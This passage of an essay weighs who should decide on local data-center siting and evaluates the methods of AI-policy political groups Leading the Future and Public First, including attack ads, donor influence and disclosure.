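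**A town that votes against a data center** has the strongest claim to a final decision. Its residents bear most of the effects, and the objectors won the vote, so they aren't a minority. Giving everyone an equal vote and giving people power in proportion to their stake lead to much the same answer here. The claim holds even if many voters have poor reasons, because a town is entitled to make mistakes about its own land.

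People elsewhere also have some stake. Suppose 5,000 residents would each lose 2 units from a data center and a million customers elsewhere would each gain a hundredth of a unit. Each side has 10,000 units at stake, so dividing power strictly in proportion to stakes would give the outsiders half. One town's refusal hardly matters to them, because the company can build somewhere else, but if every suitable town refused, it would matter a lot. Someone who cares more about national needs could therefore want a state government to have the last word, while someone who cares more about local self-government could want the town to have it.

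**Leading the Future** has a right to argue for a single set of national rules, and it may be correct that fifty sets of state rules would slow down useful work. Its methods are hard to defend by any of these standards except a very minimal version of equal say. A few donors have enough money to frighten politicians, and the group's attack advertisements against Alex Bores didn't argue about AI safety, so voters couldn't use them to assess its reasons.

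Its defenders can answer that voters still make the final choice, and that Bores's supporters were free to reply and did. This will convince people who think political spending is simply a form of speech. A better defence is that future patients can't organize, so they may need someone rich to speak for them. But those patients can't correct the donors, who also stand to make money.

Public First does slightly better overall than Leading the Future, because more Americans share its general aim and the transparency rules it supports would help outsiders judge what AI companies say. But it does worse on disclosing its own donors, and it should be open about them because it asks AI companies to be open about their risks.

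Public First could give the same defence as Anthropic, that it's responding to the other side's spending. This is a good reason to prefer two networks to one if you think the worst danger is that one industry faction will frighten every legislator. It's a much weaker reason if you share Lessig's concern, because a candidate caught between the two networks depends on both sets of funders.
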